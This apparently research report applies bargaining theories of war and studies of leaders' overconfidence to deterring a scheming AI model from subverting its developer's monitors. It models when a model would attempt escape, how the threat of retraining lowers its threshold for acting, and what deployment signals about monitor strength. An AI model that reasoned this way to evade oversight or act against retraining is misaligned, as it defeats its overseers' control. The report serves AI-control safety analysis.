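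A model that expects retraining is in B's position. Its developer could promise to leave its goals alone in return for good behaviour, but the developer would keep the power to retrain it and might later have strong reasons to do so. This is why the agent's threshold in the earlier example fell from 60% to 20% when it came to expect retraining whatever it did. Overconfidence makes an attempt more likely by raising the perceived odds of success, whereas a commitment problem does so by lowering the threshold. Better calibration would not solve a commitment problem, because a model that understands its situation perfectly may see the reason to act now more clearly.

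An advantage in striking first can also make a deal unstable. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, war does 0.1 of damage to each side, and whichever side attacks first wins 65% of the time. Each side expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, so it will hold back only if a deal gives it at least that much. No division of the prize can give both sides 0.55. Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to start a war by itself. He thinks it more often narrows the bargaining range, so that a smaller misjudgement can start one. A developer and a model may also each gain from moving first, since a developer that suspects a model can suspend it before it acts.

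### Can two rational sides both be too optimistic?

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that optimism on both sides can't lead rational states to war, even if they hold private information, at least when war starts only if both choose to fight. Their argument starts with a game of dice.

Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They then say at the same time whether they want to play. If both do, each pays a fee of less than 1/6, and whoever rolled higher wins 1 from the other. In a tie, neither wins anything. If either declines to play, neither pays anything.

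Suppose Alice rolls a 4. Bob's roll is lower in three cases out of six and higher in two, so she expects to win 1/6, which is more than the fee. If she thinks no further, she plays on a 4, 5 or 6, and so does Bob. But then she can infer from Bob's willingness to play that he has at least a 4. Her own 4 can at best tie, so she should decline. Bob reasons the same way, which leaves only 5s and 6s. Against those, a 5 can at best tie, so both decline with a 5 as well. Two players with 6s would tie and lose the fee, so if both players are rational, they never play.

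Fey and Ramsay prove that the same holds for war under fairly general conditions. Averaged over all the situations in which the two sides would fight, their chances of winning must add up to 1, and so must their shares of a settlement. For both to prefer war despite the losses from fighting, 1 would have to be at least as large as 1 plus those losses, which is impossible. Before fighting, a rational state treats its opponent's willingness to fight as evidence that it has overestimated itself or underestimated the opponent.

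The result still holds under some kinds of irrationality, such as when leaders ignore unwelcome news or fail to notice what the absence of a signal implies. It can fail if one side rules out the situation it is actually in, or if the two sides start with different beliefs that aren't explained by different information. For example, a general who is certain of an advantage he doesn't have won't reconsider when the enemy is willing to fight, because he has already ruled out the possibility that he is wrong about the advantage.

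The proof also depends on the assumption that either side can impose peace. If one state decides to fight, the other can still choose a settlement, and the terms don't depend on which of them asked for it. Fey and Ramsay make this assumption to separate mutual optimism from other causes of war, since a war that one side wanted to avoid and couldn't would have some other explanation. They don't claim that it holds in all conflicts.

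Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that Fey and Ramsay's result comes entirely from the assumption that either side can prevent war by choosing to settle. In one of their examples, each side has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1 and loses 0.25 from fighting whatever the outcome, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The available settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The side that would get 0.2 would rather fight, but its opponent chooses to settle, so under Fey and Ramsay's rules there is no war. Neither side is uncertain about anything here, so the peace can't be due to what each learns from the other's willingness to fight.

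In Slantchev and Tarar's model, a state that is satisfied with the status quo must make concessions to a dissatisfied state to avoid war. It makes a single offer, which the dissatisfied state either accepts or rejects by going to war. The dissatisfied state knows whether it is strong, with a probability *ph* of winning, or weak, with a probability *pw*. The satisfied state knows only the probability *q* that its opponent is strong. If *cD* and *cS* are the costs of war to the dissatisfied and satisfied states, a strong opponent accepts any offer of at least *ph* − *cD*, and a weak one accepts any offer of at least *pw* − *cD*.

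Let *ph* be 0.7, *pw* 0.3 and both costs 0.1. A strong opponent then has to be offered 0.6 and a weak one only 0.2. Offering 0.6 guarantees peace and leaves the satisfied state with 0.4. Offering 0.2 leaves it with 0.8 if the opponent is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.2 to it if the opponent is strong. Compared with the generous offer, the low one gains 0.4 with probability 1 − *q* and loses 0.2 with probability *q*. It is the better choice whenever *q* is below

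k = (ph − pw) / (ph − pw + cD + cS) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

At *q* = 0.5, for example, the low offer is worth 0.5 on average and the generous one 0.4, so a rational state makes the low offer and accepts an even chance of war.

Slantchev and Tarar call the satisfied state optimistic when *q* is below k, and the dissatisfied state optimistic when the dissatisfied state is strong. By these definitions, war happens in their model if, and only if, both sides are optimistic. But this is a broad notion of optimism. At *q* = 0.6, the satisfied state thinks its opponent is probably strong and puts its own chance of winning at 46%. It expects 0.36 from war, and a strong opponent expects 0.6. These add up to only 0.96, so by their own estimates both would still prefer some deal to fighting. The satisfied state makes the low offer anyway, because it expects 0.44 on average from that offer and could get only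 0.4 for certain. A strong opponent rejects the offer, so war results from a failed bargaining gamble even though the two sides' estimates were compatible.

Fey and Ramsay would call this a different cause of war, while Slantchev and Tarar consider it the way optimism causes war, so part of the dispute is about wording. They also disagree in substance about what happens once the opponent has refused the low offer. Fey and Ramsay point out that the satisfied state now knows it faces a strong opponent and would offer more if the rules of the game allowed it. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if the opponent has three possible levels of strength, the satisfied state may still be optimistic after a refusal. They add that a state that could always postpone war by talking would never need to concede anything.

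Slantchev and Tarar's argument is stronger for real crises, because few states can stop an invasion by asking for more talks. They also explain why the reasoning in the dice game is weaker when applied to states. Alice has no reason to play with a bad roll, so her agreement to play is good evidence of a high one. But a weak state may get its opponent to back down by looking willing to fight, so its apparent willingness is poorer evidence of strength.

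Neither side of the dispute says much about an agent that misjudges its own abilities. The dissatisfied state in the offer model knows its true odds, so it never goes to war by mistake, whereas a scheming model might misjudge its odds and try to subvert its controls when it would have done better not to.

### A model can act alone

A model can make an attempt without anyone's consent. The coding agent can submit a bad patch whether or not its developer wants a contest, and the developer can't respond by settling. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, analyse conflicts that either side can start alone. They look for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. If there is any situation in which just one side expects to do better by fighting, every equilibrium without randomised choices carries some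 risk of war, so war never requires optimism on both sides. If there is no such situation, a peaceful equilibrium exists.

A monitored model's own optimism can therefore be enough to make it act. In the table of estimates above, a state that put its chance of winning at 90% could still reach a deal with an opponent that put its own at 30%, because the opponent was willing to accept little. But a developer's doubts about its monitors don't make a model less likely to act unless they lead the developer to change something. A developer that overrates its monitors may also give the model more access and look less hard for mistakes.

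The model also usually has no offer to consider. In Slantchev and Tarar's game, if the satisfied state knew that its opponent's chance of winning had risen from 30% to 70%, it would raise its offer from 0.2 to 0.6 and avoid war. A developer doesn't raise its offer, because a scheming model hides that it is dissatisfied. H stays at 60 even if the agent's perceived odds rise by 40 points, so the agent can act on its optimism only by making an attempt, whereas a state could demand better terms. Deals with models might change this and are one possible way to repair the deterrence argument.

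### What a developer's confidence tells the model

The lesson of the dice game might still apply to a model that can act alone. A developer that gives a model access to a valuable system presumably thinks it can cope with an attempt. Perhaps a rational model should treat that access as evidence that it has overestimated itself.

Suppose the monitors at the online shop are either strong, in which case an attempt succeeds 20% of the time, or weak, in which case it succeeds 80% of the time. From what it has seen, the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that they are weak. Its perceived odds are then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, which is above its threshold of 60%. But the agent also knows that the developer tests its monitors and deploys the agent only if they pass. Say that strong monitors pass 90% of the time and weak ones 30%. Given that the developer did deploy it, the agent should lower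 its probability that the monitors are weak to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.57

Its perceived odds fall to about 54%, and it holds back.

This works only if the developer would probably not have deployed the agent behind weak monitors. If commercial pressure would have led the developer to deploy the agent whatever the tests showed, the agent learns nothing from the deployment, and its estimate of its odds of success stays at 68%.

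A developer's confidence may also have little to do with its monitors. Bob agrees to play because he expects to win, but a developer may deploy a model because it is useful and probably has no dangerous goals. Anthropic's sabotage reports rely more on the model being disinclined to sabotage than on monitoring. A scheming model that read such a report would learn that its developer trusts it, but would have little reason to think the developer would catch it.

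Even honest and demanding tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought of. If the agent really has found a weakness that nobody tested for, it can learn little about that weakness from the developer's confidence. But an overconfident agent would find this argument just as convincing. It can dismiss the developer's confidence as ignorance, much as a general can assume the enemy is confident only because they don't know about his secret weapon.

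An agent can also make the inference correctly and still act, because its initial belief was too far off. If it begins 95% sure that the monitors are weak, its perceived odds are 77%. The same evidence lowers them only to about 72%, well above the threshold. Fey and Ramsay's result does not cover this kind of error, which could come from training rather than from anything the agent observed.

The inference can also lead a pessimistic side to attack. In a conflict that either side can start, a side's decision matters only if its opponent isn't already attacking, so it should reason as if that were the case. In an example from Fey and Ramsay's 2019 paper, a state that knows only its own strength puts its chance of victory at 55%. Fighting brings losses of 0.1, so war is worth 0.45 to it, less than the 0.5 it gets from peace. But if the opponent would attack unless it had a particular vulnerability,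 its failure to attack reveals that vulnerability. The state then raises its estimate to 65%, which makes war worth 0.55, so it fights. In another of their examples, similar reasoning makes an optimistic state hold back.

A scheming model that is still running could reason like the pessimist. It may infer that its developer hasn't discovered its goals, because the developer would probably have retrained or withdrawn a model whose goals it had discovered. It may then conclude that the monitors are weak, although they may not have had anything to find yet. Whether a developer's behaviour makes a model more or less cautious therefore depends on what the model thinks the developer would have done if it had discovered the model's goals.

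### Why humans and AI systems may disagree about the odds

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory to conflict between people and AI, and argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms would be especially strong there. The paper concerns AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and might act together much as a state does. Such systems are very different from one agent on an online shop's servers, but many of the reasons to expect disagreement about the odds apply to both.

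Goldstein starts with how hard it is to measure what AI systems can do. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a conflict. Developers have limited insight into how a system reaches its goals, and it may behave differently in a new setting than it did in tests. There are no earlier wars between humans and AI systems to learn from. The two sides would fight largely by digital means, at speeds people can't follow, and would have very different strengths.

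As Goldstein acknowledges, this shows only that the odds are hard to estimate. The two sides could be equally unsure and still agree. He therefore gives three further reasons to expect them to disagree. Humans and AI systems may analyse evidence differently. Both may bluff, and a bluff is harder to see through when nobody has a good estimate. Humans are also likely to be overconfident, because many people doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents. They may assume that the systems will always be docile, and so put their own chance of victory at 100%.

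Human overconfidence could cause a war even if the AI side judged its chances correctly. Suppose again that war destroys 20% of the prize, and that the AI side has a 30% chance of winning and knows it. It would accept any share above 0.24. Humans who are certain of victory expect 0.8 from war and refuse anything less, so the demands add up to 1.04 and no deal exists. (Readers who check this against Goldstein's paper should note that it misstates the upper end of the bargaining range. If A wins with probability *p*, the most that A can get in a deal is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), whereas the paper gives (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is what B expects from war.)

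Goldstein cites Fey and Ramsay's 2007 article but doesn't address its objection that, if AI systems and humans are both rational, each should ask why the other is willing to fight. His best reply is probably that the two sides may analyse evidence differently, since Fey and Ramsay's result can fail when the sides start from different beliefs. It is less clear that current models differ from us in this way. They learn largely from human writing, so they may share our mistakes, including overrating their chances. The AI models described in their training data are also mostly earlier and weaker ones, which could lead a new model to underrate itself.

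The odds of success are also easier to measure for a monitored model than for a hypothetical war. The developer can stage attacks and record how often they succeed, at least for the attacks it can think of, while no state has such a record before a new kind of war. The model doesn't automatically get this record, so testing can improve the developer's estimate without improving the model's. The gap between the two estimates could then grow without either side becoming less rational.

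Goldstein's other main concern is that AI systems will keep getting stronger, which creates the commitment problem described above. Humans might want to act before the balance of power shifts against them, and AI systems might strike first because they expect this. Some of the things the two sides would most want to bargain over would also shift the balance. For example, an AI system that accepts an off-switch has less power afterwards to enforce whatever it got in return. A single monitored model is often the side losing power, because it faces retraining or replacement.

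### What developers can do that states cannot

The comparison with war has limits, mainly because a developer has more access to its own model than a government has to a foreign leader. The developer can do something close to looking inside the model's mind, running the same crisis a thousand times, and rewriting the model's beliefs.

In principle, inspection could remove the private information that Fearon's first mechanism requires. Clifton suggests that advanced AI systems might avoid conflict by making copies of themselves and letting opponents inspect them. A developer already has the model's weights and can inspect them without its permission. But nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals or its perceived odds from its weights, and Clifton notes that some facts about how a complex system would behave may be impossible to learn without running it. Even if inspection showed the developer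 what the model believes, it would not correct the model's beliefs about the developer.

Copying is more useful today. A developer can put many copies of a model in the same staged situation, ask them to estimate their odds of success, and see how many act. Because this covers the opportunities the model turns down as well as those it takes, it avoids the bias that the strategist's curse creates in the record of wars, as long as the copies believe the situation is real.

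States try to change an opponent's estimate of its odds by sending signals, which the opponent may not believe. A developer can instead train the model on its own successes and failures until its estimates improve, or try to remove the goals that would make an attempt worthwhile. But training that changes the odds a model gives when asked may not change the odds implied by its choices.

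## How far leaders overestimate their odds before wars

Theories of war explain how overestimating the odds can cause a war, but not how often leaders overestimate them by enough to cause one. Heads of government have spies and advisers to help them judge their odds, and a great deal to lose if they are wrong. If they often misjudge their odds anyway, we can't assume in a safety argument that a model will judge its own odds well just because it would lose a lot if caught.

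### The claim about every major war

Van Evera's *Causes of War* names five conditions that make war more likely, and regards false optimism about the outcome as the only one that is still common. He claims that in the run-up to each major war from 1740 onwards, there was "at least some false optimism" about how the two sides' strength compared. The political scientist Dominic Johnson quotes this claim in *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), a commentary for RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. Johnson's book *Overconfidence and War* (2004) argues that leaders systematically overestimate their power, and that this helps explain why they fight when a settlement would have left both sides better off.

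Examples are easy to find.

| War | Forecast by the side that attacked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Japan in China, 1937 | Army leaders expected to win within three months | China was still fighting when Japan surrendered in 1945 |
| Soviet Union in Finland, 1939 | Diplomats said it would take three days | The Soviet Union gained territory after more than three months of heavy losses |
| North Korea in South Korea, 1950 | Kim Il Sung told Stalin it would take three days | The war lasted three years and ended close to where it began |
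| Israel in Lebanon, 1982 | Ariel Sharon expected troops home in six weeks | They stayed for three years |

Such forecasts are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they look, because leaders may not believe them. A general who tells departing soldiers that they will soon be home may only want to cheer them up. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, acknowledge that leaders also feign confidence to win public support or to frighten rivals. Governments' actions are more convincing evidence. In 1870 the French army gave its officers maps of Prussia but not of France, and in 1939 Soviet commanders warned their advance units not to cross into Sweden by mistake, neither of which makes much sense as a bluff.

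The claim about every major war is also easy to satisfy, because it requires only some false optimism. A government at war employs thousands of people, and a historian who looks for an overconfident officer will probably find one. Geoffrey Blainey, who traced wars to disagreements about relative strength, saw a related problem. A Hoover Institution essay quotes him calling the idea that misunderstanding causes war "a description masquerading as an explanation". He argues that at least one side has misjudged its bargaining position before every war, so the misjudgement doesn't explain why one dispute led to war and another didn't.

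Even leaders who judged their odds perfectly would lose many wars they expected to win. If every leader who attacked had a 60% chance of winning and knew it, 40% of them would still lose. Their governments' papers would show that they had expected to win, and that expectation would have been reasonable.

### Russia in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. One force drove south from Belarus towards Kyiv, while airborne troops landed at an airfield just outside the city. Ukrainian forces held the capital, and by early April Russia had withdrawn from the area around it.

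Johnson argues in the RSIS commentary that Russia overestimated its own strategy, logistics and manpower, and underestimated Ukraine's ability and will to resist, the breadth of sanctions, and how much help Ukraine's allies would send. The best evidence for this is Russia's attempt to seize Kyiv at the start, since a government that expected long and determined resistance would hardly have planned to open the war that way.

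If a quick victory requires the capital to fall, the enemy army to give up, the enemy's allies to stay out and the sanctions to be bearable, a government that moderately overestimates the chance of each could badly overestimate its odds of winning quickly. Errors compound in the same way for a model whose plan takes many steps.

Many outside observers also expected Russia to win quickly, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress a few weeks before the invasion that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, and he had no reason to flatter the Russian army. When rivals and neutral observers make the same mistake as the attacker, at least part of it probably comes from the evidence they share, such as the size of the two armies on paper. Russia's defeat at Kyiv therefore shows that it overestimated its odds,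 but not how much of the error was specific to Russia.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States ended in a much worse defeat, but its leaders had a more realistic view of their odds. In the summer of 1941, after Japan occupied southern French Indochina, the United States cut off oil exports to Japan. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States and had reserves for two years at most. To get the embargo lifted, Japan would have had to give up much of what it had conquered in China.

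Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. In early September 1941, the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, compared Japan to a patient who would get steadily worse without an operation, which was dangerous but might save him.

Leaders who think like this can still attack if they put their odds above their action threshold. Suppose they value a settlement that keeps their empire at 100, defeat at 0 and giving in to the embargo at 15. Their threshold is then 15%, so they attack even if they put their odds of getting that settlement at only 25%. More accurate information about American strength might not have stopped them. The United States imposed the embargo to restrain Japan, but the embargo also made holding back less attractive and gave Japan a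 reason to act before its oil ran out. A developer who threatens to retrain a model regardless of how it behaves makes the same mistake, because the model then has less to gain from holding back and a reason to act before it is retrained.

Japan's leaders hoped early defeats would demoralise the United States into settling, but the attack on Pearl Harbor had the opposite effect. Some were also more optimistic than Yamamoto. The army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, told the emperor that the first campaign in the Pacific would take about three months. The emperor reminded him that in 1937, as army minister, he had promised to finish the war in China in about one month, and it had now lasted four years. The decision to go to war was therefore partly a gamble at odds Japan's leaders knew to be poor and partly a misjudgement of how the United States would respond.

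They may also have been more willing to gamble than the formula implies. Johnson mentions in passing that loss aversion contributed to the decision. People who face a certain loss often prefer a gamble that is worse on average. In a test by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979), 92% of participants preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. Leaders who feel the same way about losing an empire would attack at odds below the formula's threshold.

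Johnson and colleagues distinguish overconfidence from risk-taking. An overconfident state attacks because it believes it will win, while a risk-taking state attacks although it knows it will probably lose. Both appear in the record as states that started wars and lost them. Estimating its odds more accurately might stop the overconfident state, but could leave the risk-taking state as willing to attack as before.

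### Measuring overconfidence directly

One lost war can't show that a leader's estimate was wrong. If a general gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses, he may have misjudged his odds or been unlucky. The usual solution is to measure calibration over many judgements. This is hard for wars because they are rare and leaders seldom state their odds as numbers.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed the people who advise leaders. The respondents were 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who took the surveys at four institutions for advanced military education between 2015 and 2023. In most classes, more than 90% took part. Each survey asked for the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world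 combined. In total, the officials made 63,130 judgements.

Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true about 58% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman compares the officials with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament about world politics, and with 775 people recruited online to take one of the officials' surveys.

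| Stated chance | True, officials | True, tournament forecasters | True, online recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The officials did about as well as the online recruits and much worse than the tournament forecasters, although the forecasters answered different questions. The officials were not well calibrated, despite their professional experience and their interest in being right.

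The officials knew something about the subject, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Friedman scored each answer by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% did worse than 0.250, because their excess certainty more than offset what they knew. Friedman calculates that 96% would have scored better by being less certain of every answer.

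These mistakes matter for deterrence because they are large when estimates are high, which is when people decide to act. Suppose a leader would attack only if the odds were above 60%, and judged plans as the officials judged statements. A plan the leader rated at 80% would seem well above that threshold, but such plans would succeed only 55% of the time.

Applying the figures to wars would be a mistake without further evidence. Most of the statements concerned facts, and only 2,546 of the judgements were forecasts. The officials did not estimate their own side's chance of winning a war they were considering. They were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their factual judgements, but Friedman could not ensure that the two kinds of question were equally hard. The surveys also measured quick impressions, whereas a government planning a war has months to check its impressions.

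Friedman calls any estimate too close to 0% or 100% "overconfident", so the term covers underestimating one's odds of success as well as overestimating them. For example, statements that the officials gave a 10% chance of being true were true 32% of the time. An actor who similarly underestimated a plan that looked unlikely to succeed would be deterred too easily.

But the officials tended to overestimate the chance that the statement they were given was true. For example, Friedman asked half of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Someone who asks "will this plan work?" may therefore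 get a higher estimate than someone who asks "will this plan fail?" and subtracts the answer from 100%.

Friedman also tested a remedy by having 689 randomly chosen officials first read a short explanation, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who didn't read it, and almost all of the improvement came from being less certain. The effect is impressive for reading that took two minutes on average, but these officials still did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. The study also didn't test whether the improvement lasted.

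Studies of formal intelligence forecasts have more mixed results, which suggests that overconfidence isn't inevitable among professionals. Friedman reports that David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts on the Middle East and found them systematically underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. A third study, of 99 American forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. Analysts who write for demanding readers and get feedback may learn caution, or their offices may discourage bold claims.

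### From overconfidence to attack

In 2006, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues used a wargame to test whether overconfident people start more fights, which calibration studies don't show. Kahneman and Renshon describe the experiment in *Hawkish Biases* (2009). The participants were recruited around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and not all of them were students. Each led a fictional country, and before playing they ranked themselves against the other players. In each of six rounds they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and they divided their country's wealth between its military, infrastructure and cash reserves. They played for real money, and a variety of strategies could win.

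Players in the experiment generally expected to do better than they did. Those who made unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident, though this link was statistically significant only for men. The experiment usefully recorded players' expectations before anyone knew the result. But the researchers didn't assign confidence at random, so some other trait, such as aggressiveness, may have made the same people both boastful and quick to attack.

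In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of War*, Bas and Schub (2016) used real states' secret alliances to measure optimism that an opponent can't see. A state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent thinks, so two states that both have one can each expect to do better in a war than the other would predict. They found that conflict was more likely between such states. Their comparison includes pairs of states that stayed at peace, which histories of wars leave out.

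A state with a secret ally has good reason to be confident, though, and its only mistake is not knowing about its opponent's ally. Bas and Schub's result is therefore evidence that private information leads to conflict, but it doesn't show how often leaders simply misjudge their own strength. A model that has found a real gap in its monitoring is in a similar position to the state with a secret ally.

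### Why leaders might overestimate their odds

Psychologists have found that people rate themselves too highly, think they control more than they do, and expect their own future to go better than other people's. They call these habits positive illusions. In a survey that Kahneman and Renshon cite, 94% of university professors rated themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. In experiments, people were more willing to bet on a die if they rolled it themselves. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, but only about a third of small businesses succeed.

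The strategist's curse also affects the figure for founders, since people who thought their business would probably fail mostly didn't start one. One study found much less unrealistic optimism among Japanese participants than among Canadians, so the habits may also vary by culture.

Organisations can add to a leader's overconfidence. Van Evera, in *What Were They Thinking?*, his lecture notes on misperception and war, argues that large organisations spread flattering myths to motivate their staff and tend to suppress the units that evaluate performance. Armies may come to believe their own propaganda. States also teach their citizens to think themselves braver and more inventive than their neighbours. Even a leader with sound judgement could therefore get inflated estimates from everyone who reports to him.

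None of this explains why confidence seems to rise shortly before wars. In peacetime, states often overestimate their rivals. Britain had three panics about French naval power in the mid-nineteenth century, and in the 1950s Americans feared they were behind in bombers and missiles when they were in fact ahead. Johnson and Tierney (2011), in *The Rubicon Theory of War*, attribute the change to a shift in mindset. People who are still choosing between options weigh the evidence fairly evenly. Once they feel they have decided, they focus on carrying out the decision and pay less attention to reasons against it. They also become more optimistic and feel more in control. On this account, leaders who believe that war is imminent will overestimate their odds just when an accurate estimate could still stop them.

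In a laboratory study by Peter Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney (1989), people who had been planning how to carry out a decision overestimated their control over a light more than people who had been weighing an open question. Deciding on war is very different from trying to control a light, but if the effect holds for leaders, a leader's estimate during calm deliberation would be a poor guide to the estimate he acts on. Similarly, the odds a model reports before it has settled on a plan may differ from the odds it acts on.

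### When overconfidence pays

Johnson and Fowler (2011), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, show how overconfidence can survive even if it leads to damaging defeats. In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource, and each does so if it believes it is the stronger. A lone claimant gets the resource without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one wins. Overconfidence spreads when the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

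If the resource is worth 10 and each side loses 2 by fighting, an individual with a 40% chance of being the stronger gains 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 on average from a fight, and the full 10 if the other doesn't claim the resource. An unbiased individual in the model gets nothing, because it correctly believes it is probably the weaker and stays out. An overconfident one wrongly believes it is the stronger, claims the resource and does better.

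Overconfidence helps an individual in this model because it offsets a bad decision rule. Fighting is worthwhile here at any chance of winning above 20%, but individuals in the model fight only if they think their chance is above 50%. An individual that compared its true odds with the 20% threshold would gain nothing from overestimating them. The model may therefore explain why people evolved to be overconfident, but it gives no reason to expect overconfidence in a system that calculates expected values.

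Johnson and colleagues found a similar effect among simulated states. They placed 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state multiplied its own resources by a fixed confidence factor when judging whether to attack. At the start, half the states overrated themselves and half underrated themselves. Each saw its rivals' strength accurately, so none could win by bluffing. In every round, a state attacked the neighbour it thought it was most likely to beat, if it put its odds above 50%. Its true odds depended on its actual resources, and the winner took a province.

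Over 200 simulation runs, overconfident states came to dominate. In one typical run, the winning type overestimated its resources about fourfold, though states with extreme overconfidence did badly. Overconfident states fought more often, so a few of them won a string of early victories and used the captured provinces to win more. They also tended to attack weak neighbours that were already under attack by others, which split the defence. Overconfidence helped even more when states attacked only if they thought their odds were well above 50%, but underconfidence helped when states would attack at odds below 50%.

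Most of the overconfident states did not benefit from their overconfidence, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that many of them died. The survivors dominate the final map because one large winner can replace dozens of losers. The simulation also had no defensive alliances, which could have protected weak states. A developer that withdraws every model it catches would remove the overconfident ones and give them nothing like the provinces that let winning states grow. Selection among models could still favour overconfidence if developers rewarded bold successes and overlooked the failures.

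### A base rate for overconfidence before wars

To measure how much overconfidence raises the risk of war, we need to know how common it is in crises that end peacefully. Suppose 20 of 100 crises led to war, and at least one leader was overconfident before every war. If a leader was also overconfident in 60 of the 80 peaceful crises, then 20 of the 80 crises with an overconfident leader led to war, or 25%. If a leader was overconfident in only five of the peaceful crises, the figure is 20 of 25, or 80%. A historian who studies only the 20 wars can't tell these two cases apart, but deterrence works far better in the first, where most overconfident leaders hold back.

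Van Evera concedes that he did not systematically measure optimism in peacetime, though he thinks it is much less common then. Johnson's 2004 book also covers the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, neither of which led immediately to war. According to Johnson and colleagues, such case studies found that leaders' confidence varied with whether war broke out. That is the right comparison, but a handful of famous crises is too few to give a rate.

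It is also hard to see when leaders underestimated their odds, because a leader who wrongly thinks an attack would fail doesn't launch one for historians to study. Van Evera notes that misperception sometimes prevents war, for example when a state doesn't realise how insecure it is. Pessimism can also cause mistaken attacks, if a state expects to be weaker later and attacks while it can.

Hindsight also biases the evidence. Because historians know who lost, the warnings look clearer and the leaders' confidence more foolish than they did at the time. Kahneman and Renshon raise this problem about their own argument and accept that nobody can prove a bias caused any particular decision. Researchers can avoid hindsight bias by using estimates that people recorded before the outcome, as in Friedman's work and the wargame, but few governments have left such records.

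Research cited by Johnson and colleagues provides the closest thing to a base rate for wars. It found that states that started wars since 1500 lost between a quarter and a half of them. Since 1945 they have lost more than half. To measure overconfidence, we would also need to know what odds the attackers gave themselves. Attackers who lost half their wars were overconfident by 30 percentage points if they had put their odds of winning at 80%, but not if they had put them at 50% and thought that good enough. The record since 1945 suggests some overconfidence if most attackers thought they would probably win, but some states attack without believing this, as Japan did in 1941.

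We can't estimate from the historical record how often leaders overestimate their odds by enough to start a war. The measured errors of officials and analysts range from underconfidence in the Canadian forecasts to more than 30 points of overconfidence in Friedman's surveys, depending on the task and the feedback they get. A reviewer could still use 30 points to stress-test a safety argument, without treating it as an estimate for any model. The coding agent, for example, has true odds of 20%, a threshold of 60% and random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. If it overrated its odds by 30 points on average, its average estimate would be 50% and it would look deterred, but random errors would still push its estimate above the threshold, and lead it to act, on about one opportunity in four.

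## How well models predict their own success

Researchers can measure a model's overconfidence much more directly than a leader's. They can ask a model for its odds of success on each of hundreds of tasks, have it attempt them all, and compare its estimates with the results. On hard tasks, models usually expect to succeed much more often than they do. But this evidence comes mostly from programming and exam questions, and a model might judge its odds of evading a monitor better or worse than its odds of fixing a bug.

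### Asking for the odds and scoring the answers

The simplest way to learn a model's perceived odds of success is to ask. Before a task, researchers show the model the problem and ask for its chance of solving it in one attempt. During a long task they can ask again after each step, and afterwards they can ask whether the finished work is correct. Estimates made beforehand matter most for deterrence, because these are the estimates available when a model decides whether to act. They are also harder to collect, because a model that reasons privately before replying could solve a short problem in its reasoning and then base its estimate on the result. Researchers therefore either switch the reasoning off or use tasks too long to solve in one reply.

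Besides average overconfidence, most studies report one or more of three scores. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) defines all three for agents. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The Brier score, which Friedman used to score officials, is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Expected calibration error groups the estimates into ranges, such as 70% to 80%, and measures the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each range. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more estimates.

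The three coding agents from the start of this report show how these scores can conflict. Each solved five of ten repairs. Agent A gave every repair a 50% chance of success, Agent B gave 90% to the five it solved and 70% to the five it failed, and Agent C gave every repair 80%.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overconfidence | none | 30 points | 30 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
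| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

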